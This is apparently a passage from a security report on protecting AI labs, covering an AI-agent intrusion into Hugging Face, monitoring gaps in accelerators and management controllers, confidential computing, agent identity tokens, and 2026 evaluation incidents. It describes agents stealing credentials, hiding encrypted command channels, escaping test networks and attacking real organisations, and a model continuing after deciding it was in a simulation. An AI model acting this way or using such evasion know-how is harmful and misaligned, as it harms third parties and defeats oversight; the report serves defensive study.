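The shared credential belonged to an access broker, a service through which staff and programs reach many clusters. A broker gives a company one place to check logins and record commands, but it needs its own access to every cluster. noze reports that a provisioning error had put this broker's account in `system:masters`, a built-in group whose members can do anything in a cluster. Kubernetes's ordinary permission rules cannot restrict that group. A worker that converted strangers' files could read the broker's credential, though it had no need to. According to OpenAI, an agent used the compromised worker's service account to read the credential, then used the credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

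Narrow permissions did work in one place. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took temporary credentials from another production machine. The credentials let the agent read information about that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to read secrets or list resources more widely.

The private network was also too open. The stolen key gave the agents the same access as Hugging Face's automated build system, which let them reach 181 devices from a machine outside the company, as noze reports. The key also got them past the network restrictions on the company's code repositories. Build jobs probably need only a few of those devices, so allowing fewer connections would have made the key much less useful.

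Of the measures in the table, a disposable sandbox would have helped most, because every later step started from a worker. It would also take the most work to build, since it still has to receive datasets and return results. Correcting the broker's permissions would have been much easier, and would have prevented one stolen credential from giving the agents administrator rights across clusters, though it would not have kept them off the workers.

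Jacob Krell, a security director at Suzu Labs, told SC Media in *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that companies treat the systems that take in and transform data as "plumbing" and concentrate their security work on applications, which may explain why these precautions were missing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the spread to exposed service credentials and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. None of this is specific to AI attackers. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a commentary on the timeline, notes that a human could have found and used the same flaws. The agents, however, could test many more paths and replace a failed one much faster.

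### Why blocking outgoing traffic was difficult

Egress limits would have helped less here than in the weight thefts described earlier. A script on each compromised worker fetched the agents' commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The workers processed datasets from that platform, so a list of approved destinations would have had to include it.

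The agents also used paste sites and more than 100 single-use addresses at a service for capturing web requests. When Hugging Face's network blocked direct outgoing connections, the agents sent traffic through a relay hosted on the platform itself, according to noze. They had used Artifactory in much the same way to leave OpenAI's network.

A stricter rule could restrict what a worker does at an approved destination. Hugging Face could route the workers' requests through a gateway that lets them download the dataset they are processing and return results to one internal store. It would refuse uploads to any other dataset, even with a valid user token. This would have broken the main command channel, though an agent might still have hidden small amounts of data in the permitted results.

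### Where the two accounts differ

The table compares OpenAI's report with the Hugging Face timeline. It draws on noze and on the timeline's summary in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Administrator rights over several internal clusters | Administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another |
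| Customer content | Five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests | Selected rows and files from private datasets, including files of 16 MB and 731 MB |
| Source code | Write access, but no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes found | Four private repositories downloaded and another change made on a branch, later deleted |

Hugging Face may be counting every cluster the broker's credential could control, while OpenAI counts those where it confirmed that agents had used their access. OpenAI's wording is not very clear. It calls the access to one cluster both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", and elsewhere in the report it refers to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. The larger count is safer for deciding what to rebuild, since an intruder may have used access without leaving a record.

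The accounts of what happened to the source code are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated workflow. Nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face's finding could be correct if its review covered what remained after the branch was gone, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. But the short-lived branch can still matter because the workflow ran code from it.

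A post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gives a third count of the stolen datasets. It found that the agents took three partial datasets of solutions to CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The agents could have accessed five datasets and taken parts of three.

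Hugging Face also found that the agents had read an internal database, but network records ruled out a bulk copy. Those records are good evidence against a large theft, though the agents could still have taken a few credentials.

### The weekend before the response

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its July disclosure, its detection system used a language model to sort security telemetry, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. But the later timeline reports that the SIEM and the tools monitoring running programs had produced signals during the attack, that the system did not raise their severity as it should have, and that nobody put them together in time.

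The agents used the shared credential on a Saturday night, and Hugging Face cut off their network access on Monday. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, shortly after the cut. The table shows the time from each of four earlier events to that last action.

| Event on Saturday, 11 July | Time (UTC) | Time until the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take the first secrets | 04:38 | 57 hours 36 minutes |
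| Agents start a privileged pod | 19:53 | 42 hours 21 minutes |
| A compromised machine joins the private network | 21:23 | 40 hours 51 minutes |
| Agents use the shared administrator credential | 22:43 | 39 hours 31 minutes |

This was still much faster than OpenAI's response. But defenders had 18 hours between the first theft and the use of the administrator credential, and acting in that time could have kept the agents out of the other clusters. The best chance came at 19:53, because a dataset worker has no ordinary reason to start a privileged pod. If someone had been paged then and had cut off the worker an hour later, the agents would have lost access half an hour before they joined the private network.

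About two thirds of the recovered actions happened on Saturday and Sunday. After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. The company does not say how it handled such signals before, but the change implies that they could wait on weekends.

Faster paging would not have been enough in July, because the system had not rated the signals as severe. SANS, a security training organisation, says the reconnaissance appeared as separate, low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. SANS recommends planting decoys such as fake credentials, similar to the tripwires OpenAI is adding. The secret with 136 keys would have been a particularly good place for a fake key, because the agents tested the credentials they found.

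### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days of that period.

The reconstruction depended partly on luck. The agents had used a code sandbox at another company as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The work then had three main parts:

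1. Investigators matched entries in the recovered logs to commands and to answers that the agents had submitted to the hacking test.
2. They compared those actions with Hugging Face's own records from the processing machines, the pods and the programming interface through which outside software uses the platform.
3. They decoded messages that the agents had split into pieces, compressed and encrypted.

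The comparison in step 2 matters because the agents had administrator access to the sandbox and could have changed its logs, but could not have changed Hugging Face's. The recovered material was also misleading in places. SANS describes more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' written reasoning and with test code that resembled real malware.

noze reports that searching the logs without decoding the messages found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If a defender had replaced only those credentials, the other three quarters would still have worked. Hugging Face was therefore sensible to replace other secrets as a precaution, even without proof that the agents had taken them.

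Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. The agents stored files in public Hugging Face repositories. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-monitoring company retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it found in two of them. The files include the agents' tools, command output and stolen material. They were uploaded over eight and a half hours, about 8% of the campaign, but those hours cover the spread through the clusters. Since an uninvolved company could download the files, Hugging Face had to assume that others had copies too.

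### Why hosted models refused to help

To analyse so many events quickly, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' interfaces. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. A request to explain an attack contains much of the same text as a request to carry one out, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

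Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The model helped decode the messages, list the affected credentials and build the timeline. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, which contained credentials, inside the company.

The initial detection had already worked by the time the refusals hampered the investigation. Help Net Security therefore overstates the case when it says that effective defence would have been impossible without a model free of such filters. Hugging Face has not published how much time it lost.

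OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and similar programmes give approved security staff access to models with fewer restrictions. Approval before an incident could prevent the refusals, but the defender would still have to send stolen credentials and attack records to another company. Hugging Face recommends that organisations prepare for incidents by testing a model they can run in-house. That is good advice for those with the hardware, and a smaller company could arrange in advance to use an outside investigator's hardware.

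The chip maker Nvidia used the case to argue that defenders need open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that in some situations open models may help attackers at least as much. The incident supports Nvidia on the narrow point that a defender benefits from a model it controls. It is poor evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers, because the attackers were closed models whose filters OpenAI had turned off.

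### What Hugging Face rebuilt and changed

Hugging Face closed both routes for attacking a worker through a dataset, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the compromised machines. SANS also favours rebuilding from trusted copies, since a reconstruction of an attack may include steps that never happened. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

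Hugging Face also made two changes that match steps in the attack. It introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters and blocked pods from reaching the service that issues a machine's cloud credentials. It had to replace the stolen keys, but the new ones also need to be stored separately from each other. If all 136 were put back into one secret, any program that read it would obtain them all.

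## What can the controls not see in accelerators and management hardware?

The four controls provide very little visibility into what an accelerator computes, holds in memory, or sends directly to other machines. Visibility is similarly limited for management controllers, the small computers that administer servers. An EDR sensor gets its information from the kernel of the server's operating system, and much of this activity bypasses the kernel.

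### A second computer inside the server

An accelerator has its own processors, firmware and memory. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU studied in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), has 80 GB of memory and several small control processors. The server that contains the accelerator, called the host, gives it a program and data, and the accelerator then works on its own. They exchange data by direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without involving the server's main processor.

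A sensor on the host can report that `python evaluate.py` opened the accelerator and ran for 20 minutes. If the script also mined cryptocurrency on the accelerator, the record could be identical.

Counting the commands the host sends doesn't help much either. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) uses a custom test program that imitates a language model producing text. Each step took about 181 separate commands, but software can record the whole sequence once and start it with a single command. Developers do this for speed, and it leaves a sensor with even less to observe.

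### Transfers that bypass the kernel

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write memory on another machine without either operating system handling each transfer. Training clusters use RDMA because their accelerators exchange so much data that going through the kernel would slow them down. InfiniBand, a type of network common in these clusters, carries RDMA traffic between machines. NVLink connects NVIDIA GPUs directly to each other.

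Host firewalls and most EDR sensors inspect traffic in the kernel. They can see a program set up an RDMA connection, but not the data that follows, because it bypasses the kernel. A 400 Gbit/s card can copy a 1 TB checkpoint to another machine this way in 20 seconds.

The copy is still inside the cluster, where a separate device can limit what leaves. But the intruder may have moved it to a machine with better outbound access, bypassing any rules that only the host enforces. The network therefore has to enforce the rules. InfiniBand switches can divide machines into partitions and drop traffic between them, so administrators can give each training job its own partition.

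### What the hardware does report

An accelerator's driver reports which processes are running on the accelerator, how busy it is, how much memory and power it uses, and how much data crosses its links. Network cards and switches count the bytes passing through each port. Operations staff collect these numbers to find faults, but security staff can use them too. For example, an accelerator that is busy when the scheduler has given it no job may be mining cryptocurrency.

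Asad and Grunseid found that an earlier program could leave a GPU in a bad state where it reports 100% utilisation and draws extra power. Staff should look for a running process before treating these readings as a sign of theft.

Byte counters work well for spotting traffic where there should be none, but they are poor at detecting a theft during training. A 400 Gbit/s network card that is 30% busy on average sends about 1,300 TB a day, so stealing a 1 TB checkpoint would add less than 0.1% to that day's traffic.

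An intruder with administrator rights on the server can falsify the numbers the driver reports. The switch and the rack's power meter are separate from the server, so a mismatch between their readings and the driver's is worth an alert.

### Firewalls on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField, is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It can filter RDMA traffic, which bypasses the host's kernel. If administrators prevent the host from changing the card's settings, its filtering rules still apply after an intruder takes over the server. DPUs could therefore extend microsegmentation to RDMA traffic while letting the machines in each job exchange data at full speed.

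A DPU cannot monitor NVLink traffic, which does not pass through the network card. It also cannot read encrypted data and may be unable to identify which program on the server sent a packet, so it complements a host sensor rather than replacing one. Each DPU is another computer to patch, and the account that configures all of them needs the same protection as the control plane.

### Management controllers

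A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. It runs even when the server is off. Administrators use it to turn machines on, reinstall operating systems and update firmware remotely, and an intruder who controls it can do the same.

Ordinary EDR sensors run inside the server's operating system, which has no control over the BMC. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) points out that BMC firmware has full access to the system's resources. Customers usually cannot install a sensor on the BMC, because the manufacturer controls its software.

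In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to server manufacturers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let an attacker bypass the login remotely. SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the affected manufacturers and reports that an attacker could install malware, change firmware or damage the motherboard.

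AMI released patches that month. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 16 July to address it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, as Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes. CISA does not name victims in the list, so readers cannot tell from it whether attackers used the flaw against an AI cluster.

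Censys warns that traditional network controls offer little protection once an intruder controls a BMC. That is true for the server it manages, but segmentation can still keep intruders from reaching the BMC or moving from it to other BMCs. Administrators should put BMCs on their own network, accept connections only from a few administrators' machines, and refuse connections between BMCs. They should turn off any unneeded internal link between a server and its BMC, because an intruder on the server could reach the BMC through it without using the management network.

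BMCs can also send records of logins and firmware changes to a SIEM. A compromised BMC can falsify its own records, so staff should compare them with records from the management network. Reinstalling a server's operating system does not remove altered BMC firmware, so responders must also check or replace the firmware.

### How confidential computing releases the weights

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the host's operating system or the BMC. The server's processor encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine with a key that the host's software never has. The GPU closes off a region of its own memory. Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

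A developer could use NVIDIA's GPUs to release weights in five steps. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part of the process on an H100.

1. The GPU starts from code that nobody can change. This code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the next. The GPU records a hash of each piece, called a measurement. The server's processor also measures the software that starts in the virtual machine.
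2. The virtual machine's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU sends an attestation report with 64 measurement records. It signs the report with a key that depends on a secret burned into the chip during manufacture. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The server's processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
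4. A key service, which the developer runs elsewhere, checks the results against its list of approved hardware and software. If everything matches, it sends the virtual machine the key to the encrypted weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key from step 2, and puts them in memory that the host can read. The GPU copies them and decrypts them inside its protected region.

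Unlike a token check, this protects the weights if a thief uses a stolen token to copy the file from storage. The thief would have only encrypted weights and could not get the key without an approved machine running approved software.

But approved software can still have flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code was loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct. An intruder who takes over an approved inference server is inside the protected area and can read the weights there.

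Gu and colleagues also found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands between the virtual machine and the GPU but left much of the surrounding information readable to the host. An intruder on the host could see when the driver issued commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting that information too. They could test only one GPU at a time and had no access to NVIDIA's closed software, so they could not rule out other leaks.

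### Shutting out the defender

When a GPU's confidential mode is off, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's memory and many of its control registers. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations with the mode on, and 99.78% returned zero, while 1,042 returned some other value. A defender's sensor on the host would get the same zeros as an intruder.

NVIDIA also disables precise timers and the tools that record individual GPU programs, because either could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to expect only processor-side measurements and measurements of the system's overall speed.

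The developer can put a sensor inside the virtual machine, where it can still see processes, files and connections. This has two drawbacks:

- An intruder who gains administrator rights in the virtual machine can disable the sensor, and a sensor on the host cannot look inside to see what happened. An alarm for missing reports would still work.
- If the sensor is part of the measured software, the key service has to approve a new measurement whenever the sensor's program changes.

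The trade is worthwhile for inference servers that run a small, fixed set of programs, because defenders know what to expect there and lose little by seeing less. It is a poor choice for sandboxes where models write and run their own code, because defenders need to see as much as possible there and the sandbox should not contain the weights anyway.

### A thousand-dollar attack

Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs after the H100, still relies on the trusted execution environment of the server's processor for its memory isolation and code checks. Someone who breaks into that environment can reach the weights without attacking the GPU. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can shut out the host by themselves and that verify each other's identity before exchanging data.

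The draft also notes that commercial designs exclude physical attacks. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack with a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign valid reports for software that had no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads outside the protected area while passing the checks. Newer AMD processors were vulnerable to a related attack.

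The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that fixing this requires a hardware change. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) agrees and adds that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. As *AMD SEV-SNP* observes, the company that runs the host's software usually also houses the machine, so cloud customers have to trust that company with the hardware even though they distrust it as the software's operator.

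Guards and locked racks make the attack harder on a developer's own servers, but they don't help if the key service accepts any genuine processor, because an attacker could extract a key from a machine at home and use it to request the weights. The key service should accept only specific machines.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the report matches one of these certificates. An attestation key stolen from a different machine fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Sakurai works for Acompany, which developed the tool.

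Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. AMD's version ties a machine to a registered cloud provider. None of these schemes protects against a technician with access to an approved machine, so the developer still needs physical security. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present wherever staff can reach the hardware.

### What developers can buy now

Confidential mode is already fast enough for many inference services. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight Blackwell GPUs with the mode on and off. Turning it on slowed well-configured inference by about 1% to 3%, but unsuitable software settings raised the loss to between 30% and 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

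Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. It took 10% to 13% longer in most tests, and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit numbers. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, a 10% to 13% slowdown on 8,000 accelerators would cost $14 million to $18 million a year.

A cluster of that size would probably lose more. Confidential mode blocks direct RDMA between GPU memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange data inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers they tested do not yet support it.

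| Problem | Available now | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA traffic bypasses the host's sensor | Switch partitions, byte counters and DPUs | |
| An intruder controls a BMC | Patches, a separate management network and firmware checks | Chips that verify BMC firmware, on servers without them |
| An intruder controls the host | Confidential mode, mainly for inference | Accelerators that isolate themselves without the processor's help |
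| Confidential training over many machines | A slower route through the processors | GPUs and network cards that support TDISP |
| Someone attacks the memory physically | Guarded buildings and lists of approved processors | Memory encryption that changes with every write, and tamper protection |

Patching BMCs and separating their network should come first, because neither step depends on new accelerators and attackers have already exploited the weakness in BMCs. Confidential inference is a sensible next step for a developer whose hardware supports it.

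Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Tamper-proof hardware of this kind will take longer. Thiergart and colleagues say that new security features take years to develop and that developers have to approach chip makers early in a chip's design. They leave open whether accelerators that meet their draft's requirements will be available in time for laboratories that want SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029.

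## Can the controls handle an AI agent as a user?

The controls can identify an AI agent and limit what it can reach, but they do not reliably show whether a permitted action is part of its task. If an agent has permission to read a checkpoint to evaluate it, the storage log looks the same when the agent reads the checkpoint for another reason. Employees can misuse their access this way too, but agents act too fast and in numbers too large for people to check each action.

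### What changes when the user is an agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model. The agent's software sends the model the instructions and the results so far, the model chooses a tool, and the software runs it. This repeats until the task ends. An ordinary job's code largely determines in advance which files it will read, but an agent chooses them as it goes, so administrators have to guess which permissions it will need. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among its open questions.

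Agents often work with the permissions of a person or a service. If an agent uses a researcher's session, its actions are logged under the researcher's name, and investigators cannot tell which of the two deleted a file. An agent can also start other agents. If one agent starts three, each of those starts three more, and each of those nine does the same, 40 agents are working on a single request, possibly all under one name.

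Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each made one tool call every ten seconds, they would make 259 million calls a day, about 50 times as many as in the earlier logging example. The records would take up only about 1 TB a day. But if one call in 100,000 needed a person's approval, and each approval took five minutes, 27 people would spend their whole working day approving calls.

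The hardest actions to control are those that every rule allows but nobody wants. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free storage and lets it delete old checkpoints, and the agent deletes the only copy of one that a colleague needs. This can happen even when the agent's token is valid, its permission is correct and the log is complete.

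Outsiders can also cause such actions through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that hidden instructions cannot make it reveal them. But the agent's software could still use the credentials to carry out a harmful call that the model requests.

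### A separate identity for each agent

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier and recommend short-lived credentials. A developer can go further and give each run of an agent its own identity, which lets staff stop one run without affecting the others. But a new identity has no past behaviour for a detection tool to compare against, so the log should record both the run and the agent it belongs to. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task.

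Many agents do not have their own identities. According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), platforms that host agents tend to use one credential for all the agents in a customer's installation. The person who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the services it will use. When agents share a credential, those services cannot tell which agent did what.

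Carleton proposes that the platform sign a statement identifying each agent. The customer's administrator configures a service once to trust the platform, and the service then accepts new agents without registering them. This would make it much easier to give each agent its own identity, but anyone who stole the platform's signing key could create fake agents that the service would accept. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and does not represent the company's position.

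### A delegation chain and its log entry

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the Internet standard RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent's token names only the person, so a service cannot tell the agent from the person. With delegation, the token names both the person and the agent.

Suppose the researcher `mlee` asks a planning agent to test a checkpoint, and the planning agent starts an evaluation agent to run the test. The names and values below are invented.

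1. `mlee` logs in and approves the task. A token service issues a token that names `mlee` as the person and run 88 of the planning agent as the actor.
2. The planning agent starts run 19 of the evaluation agent and passes it this token.
3. The evaluation agent sends the token service the token it received, along with a second token that proves its own identity. The service checks whether this agent may act for `mlee`, then issues a new token that lasts 15 minutes.
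4. The weights store checks the new token and returns the checkpoint.

The new token contains these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "research-cluster-issuer",
  "sub": "mlee",
  "aud": "weights-storage",
  "exp": 1790087300,
  "scope": "checkpoint-1200:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://lab/agent/evaluate/run-19",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://lab/agent/plan/run-88"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The scope limits the token to reading one checkpoint, even if `mlee` has permission to read and delete 40.

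Under the standard, the weights store must ignore the inner name when it decides whether to allow the read. The store will therefore allow the read if the evaluation agent has permission, even if the planning agent does not. The token service has to prevent this in step 3, when the token it receives still lists the planning agent as the current actor. The exchange also does not link the two tokens, so cancelling the first may leave the second working until it expires.

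The table shows the entry that the weights store should write. Every row except the last follows the minimum list in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | `spiffe://lab/agent/evaluate/run-19` |
| Acting for | `mlee` |
| Resource | `checkpoint-1200` |
| Action and decision | Read, allowed |
| Time and request | 22 September 2026, 14:13:25 UTC, request `r-8d4` |
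| Risk information used | Approved software, no open alerts |
| Access withdrawn, and why | None |
| Earlier agent | `spiffe://lab/agent/plan/run-88` |

Under the draft, operators should be able to reconstruct the whole chain, so the entry should include the last row too. Without it, investigators would need the token service's records to find out that a planning agent was involved.

The entry doesn't show why the agent read the checkpoint. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could record their intent in a tamper-proof way, but such a record would still be only the agent's own account.

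### Turning a task into permissions

The scope in the example was easy to choose because the task involved one known file. A task like "Find out why training slowed down last night" could require access to dozens of logs, several machines and perhaps a checkpoint. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn such a task into a list of permissions, but their draft doesn't cover how. Producing that list is the hardest part of applying least privilege to agents. If the agent's own model writes it, somebody else has to check it.

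The draft recommends transaction tokens for calls that pass between several services. Each token is tied to the details of one transaction, such as the payment amount, and does not work for a different transaction or a changed amount.

The token service can also ask a person to approve an unusually powerful request, for example through a phone notification. A click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough, because the agent's software controls that window. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing approval protocol is a poor fit for questions that arise during a task.

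### Where the standards stand

RFC 8693 dates from January 2020 and is ready to use, but the rules for agents are still drafts. The workload identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Internet standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that it has approved it.

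Support for long delegation chains needs further work. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges, and propose six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent delegation across token types or to mark whether an actor is a person or an agent. Two companies could therefore both follow RFC 8693 and still be unable to interpret each other's chains.

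NIST is at an earlier stage. It collected comments on its concept paper until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November talk, still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. The project would initially cover agents inside an organisation and exclude unknown agents from outside. Developers can give their own agents separate identities without waiting for the project, because the components already exist.

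### Incidents in 2026

Better tokens would have made little difference to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude models were taking hacking tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

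In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Segmentation protected Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and customer data, which had no connection to the test environment, but the lack of a limit on outgoing traffic left outside systems exposed.

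Anthropic discovered the three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified the incidents, which involved six runs. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the test logs among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

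Meta and Google have also had incidents in evaluations with Irregular. An evaluator that works for several developers can expose all of them through one mistake, so developers need to test its network limits themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI tested seven models with their misuse filters disabled. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

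AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The table also includes OpenAI's September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet.

| Incident | Control that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
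| Anthropic, from April | Misconfigured limits on outgoing traffic, and no real-time monitoring of test logs | A review of old runs, about three months after the first incident |
| AISI, 25–28 July | No effective limit on what agents did with the internet access they were meant to have | AISI's own investigation |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Ineffective isolation | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes |

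AISI found incidents in 8% of runs and Anthropic in 0.004%, but these figures are not comparable because AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's runs also all came from a small part of its testing, in which the agents had open internet access.

### Do defenders have to judge an agent's purpose?

Some of this evidence suggests that strict isolation and least privilege are enough. A firewall that blocked outgoing connections by default would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. The models got out through an open path, without needing to find a new flaw. In July, Anthropic described the cause as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in what the model tries to do). Kasselman and colleagues similarly argue that existing standards can meet the core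 identity needs of agents, because agents are workloads.

But OpenAI's isolation failed again in September, after the company rebuilt it. Some tasks also need wide access. In the AISI tests, a rule against internet connections would have blocked access AISI wanted the agents to have. A monitor would have had to compare the agents' actions with the task to recognise the problem.

The models' written reasoning is one way to do this, but an unreliable one. In all four runs of the most serious Anthropic incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real system and kept going. A monitor reading that reasoning could have stopped the runs. Mythos 5 would have been harder to judge, because a monitor could have accepted its mistaken explanation. It reasoned that publishing its software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation,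 partly because the systems showed the year 2026.

The newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped on its own when it identified its target as real, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

A monitor that judges purpose also has to work at scale. With 259 million tool calls a day, one that wrongly flagged one harmless call in 10,000 would raise about 26,000 false alerts, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 270 analysts. If it wrongly flagged one in a million, three analysts would be enough. Few monitors are likely to be that accurate when they judge single calls, so it makes sense to judge whole runs and to concentrate on agents with access to weights, credentials or the internet.

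The case for putting isolation first is stronger, because isolation does not depend on understanding the model. Developers can also often turn a task's purpose into a rule. For a hacking test, the network can allow connections only to the machines in the exercise. For web research, a gateway can let an agent read pages but block it from creating accounts or publishing files. Developers then need to monitor purpose mainly where such rules cannot separate legitimate actions from illegitimate ones, such as when an agent reads a checkpoint for the wrong reason.

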